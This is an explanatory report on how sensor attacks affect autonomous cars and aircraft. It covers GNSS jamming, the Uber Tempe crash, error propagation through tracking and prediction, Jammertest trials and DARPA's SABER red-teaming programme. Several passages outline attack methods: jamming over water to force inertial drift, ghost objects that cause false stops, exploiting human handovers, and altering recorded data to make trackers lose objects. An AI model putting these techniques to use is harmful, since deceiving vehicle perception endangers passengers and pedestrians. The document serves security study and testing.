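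Matching the ground to a map works only if the ground has fixed features that still look like the map. Open water has none, and cloud hides the ground. Snow, floods and new buildings can change the ground too much for a reliable match.

A gap in matching also makes the next match harder. Suppose each map pixel covers 1 m and the software searches three standard deviations either way. With the drift above as the standard deviation, it has to try about 120 positions after one minute and more than a million after ten. Having more candidates makes a wrong place more likely to match best, especially over repetitive farmland or housing. An attacker can exploit this without falsifying the map by jamming GNSS where the camera has nothing to match, such as over the sea, so that the aircraft has only its drifting inertial navigation.

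Satellites closer to Earth could help over water. A satellite 500 km overhead is 40 times closer than a GPS satellite at 20,000 km, so each watt it transmits arrives 1,600 times stronger. The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* reports, as a preliminary result, that receivers picked up signals from the agency's two low-orbit Celeste demonstration satellites in September 2026, including during interference. Per watt, a jammer 20 km away would still arrive about 600 times stronger than a satellite 500 km overhead.

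Cars can rely more heavily on maps because they stay on known roads. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 used GPS only to find its position when the automated mode started. According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the car then used mainly lidar to compare its surroundings with a detailed map. But the automated mode worked only on routes Uber had already mapped.

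### Slowing and stopping

Slowing down can compensate for a shorter detection range. A car at speed v that starts braking after t seconds and decelerates at a needs a distance of

vt + v² / (2a)

to stop. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car that can reliably detect obstacles 30 m ahead can safely drive at up to about 62 km/h. If losing a sensor cuts that range to 15 m, the limit falls to 41 km/h.

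A car can stop when a sensor becomes unreliable, but an aeroplane in flight can't. Even for a car, stopping has risks, because it may stop somewhere dangerous or other drivers may not react in time. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many followed unexpected braking.

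An attacker may only want to make a car stop. Zhang and colleagues describe a published method for finding places where an object makes a car's planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily. They suggest that ghost objects beside the road could have the same effect. They also suggest that a sequence of false objects might hold a car at a junction indefinitely, though nobody had demonstrated this.

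A designer can limit false stops by making the car slow down on weak evidence of an obstacle and stop only on stronger evidence. Slowing gives the system more time to resolve the disagreement between sensors before the car reaches the suspected obstacle. An attacker can still delay the car but must sustain the deception for longer to stop it.

### Handing over to a person: the Tempe crash

Handing control to a person works only if they are paying attention and have enough time to react. The Tempe crash shows what can happen when neither is true. No attack was involved, and the car's system reported no sensor failures.

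On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
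| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but 0.4 seconds later the system treated the lidar detection as a new object of unknown speed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

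The software therefore took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency. By then, the car could avoid the collision only by braking harder than the software allowed. The software also suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the system gave no alert. When the delay ended, the design still did not allow hard braking if it would only soften the impact, not prevent it. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

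The failed predictions did more harm than the one-second delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and needed about 29 m to stop at 7 m/s². By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away, and full braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph.

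The human backup failed as well. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB attributes this to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It also criticises Uber for removing the second operator and rarely checking how operators behaved. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken three seconds to respond to a handover alert, in which time a car at 43 mph covers 58 m.

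An attacker could exploit this dependence on people by triggering a handover just before a hazard, or by triggering so many handovers that operators stop taking them seriously. False alarms can also lead designers to delay emergency responses, as Uber did, which delays the response to real emergencies too.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

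### Why detection scores can mislead

The sensors in the Tempe crash detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, so they would have passed a test that counted only detections. A detector's score is a poor measure of harm because tracking, prediction and planning come afterwards, and each can reduce or enlarge an error.

Suppose two detectors have the same score because each misses a pedestrian in 5 of 100 frames, and the tracker drops an object after five misses in a row. The first detector's misses are scattered, so the tracker keeps following the pedestrian. The second detector misses her in five consecutive frames as she steps into the road, and the tracker drops her.

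Discarding an object's history is also dangerous because prediction can enlarge a small error. If the software calculates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart, an error of 20 cm in one of them produces a speed error of 2 m/s. The predicted position is then wrong by 6 m three seconds ahead. With positions one second apart, the same error shifts the prediction by only 60 cm.

Zhang and colleagues found examples of both effects in their survey of sensor attacks. Researchers had shown that a neural network for predicting other vehicles' paths was easy to mislead, but Baidu Apollo uses that network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and makes no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. An attack that succeeds when the network is tested by itself may therefore not affect the car. The researchers who misled the network also found it much harder to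 sustain a prediction error for six frames than for one.

Some errors spread because several parts of the system use the same data. An error in the car's own position, for instance, shifts every object the software places on its map. Zhang and colleagues tested three such effects by altering recorded nuScenes data:

- They switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the prediction of its path disappeared. The result resembles the failure in Tempe, but here someone caused it deliberately.
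- They delayed the lidar data by one second. BEVFusion then missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
- They shifted the car's own position by less than 1 m. The software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

These demonstrations used selected scenes, so they show that the effects are possible, not how often they would occur. The team also did not produce the errors by attacking a physical sensor. Their survey leaves out driving systems in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering, with no separate tracking and planning stages to examine.

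### Testing with recordings and simulators

Recorded data is cheap to use and lets researchers repeat a test exactly, but the recorded car can't react to the fusion model's decisions. If the model would have braked at the third frame, the fourth frame still shows the view from a car that kept going. Recordings are therefore suitable for testing detection and tracking, but much less so for testing a fallback.

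A simulator can include the car's reaction, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated sensors are. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so its results are probably optimistic.

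The factory system was off that night because it switched off whenever Uber's automated mode was on. Volvo and Uber said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The brakes also had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. Testing either system alone would not have revealed these problems.

### Jammertest and other live trials

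Jammertest runs live trials for a week every September on the Norwegian island of Andøya, where Norwegian authorities launch hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks against participants' equipment. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into* (2026) describes one trial in which a helicopter's receiver received a false track leading into the sea.

The 2026 exercise included a test of SAS, Galileo's authenticated ranging service. In the earlier Belgian experiment, a receiver could use only one SAS satellite at a time, too few to calculate a position. In the 2026 test, on 16 September, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the first real-world positioning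 with the service. Validation and accreditation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

Jammertest's organiser also records signals so that developers can play back the same interference in a laboratory. But the exercise concerns satellite navigation, so a car whose receiver passes could still have a camera or lidar that is easy to deceive.

Military trials have covered more kinds of sensor. In late 2023, the United States, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles at a training area in South Australia. Cooper (2024) reports in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* that Australian scientists simulated electronic-warfare, electro-optical and navigation attacks on the vehicles. Cooper gives no results, so the article doesn't show whether the vehicles withstood the attacks.

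### DARPA's SABER programme

A red team plays the attacker and looks for any way to make a system fail. *SABER*, a programme description from the US military's research agency, DARPA, says the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Most published attacks took place in simulations or in conditions much more controlled than those on a battlefield.

SABER's red team is to combine physical objects, attacks on neural networks, hacking and electronic warfare against systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings.

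*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a 24-month plan with nine months of exercises on a ground vehicle, then nine on a drone. The ground vehicle may carry optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar and radar, while the drone has an optical camera and possibly a thermal one. The ground vehicle exercises are therefore the better test of sensor fusion.

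The exercises measure the performance of the whole system. For the ground vehicle, the measure is average speed, and for the drone it is how often it completes its mission. The red team's own score is

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the attack's time and cost on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. The plan's goal is to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

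A higher R doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, P is 0.5, and time (T) and cost (C) are both 0.8. If the team cuts T and C to 0.5, R rises by 40% although the vehicle is no slower than before. Average speed is also a poor measure of a safe fallback, because a vehicle that sensibly slows down when its sensors disagree scores worse than one that drives on and avoids a collision by luck.

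DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems in February 2026, and more contracts might follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24 months started with that contract, the programme would end in early 2028.

### What the rules require

When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash, US federal guidance gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and developers did not have to submit a safety self-assessment. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for test cars, even after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require the self-assessments and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators.

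These recommendations cover the safety of test drives. They would not specifically require a developer to show what a car does when someone jams or spoofs its sensors.

In aviation, the standard for certifying the new multi-constellation receivers is still to come.

The US military has a six-phase procedure for testing cybersecurity, which ends with a simulated attack. According to Bastian, it had no equivalent for AI security as of March 2025. He also reported that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that these teams had no testing ground for combining physical and digital attacks.
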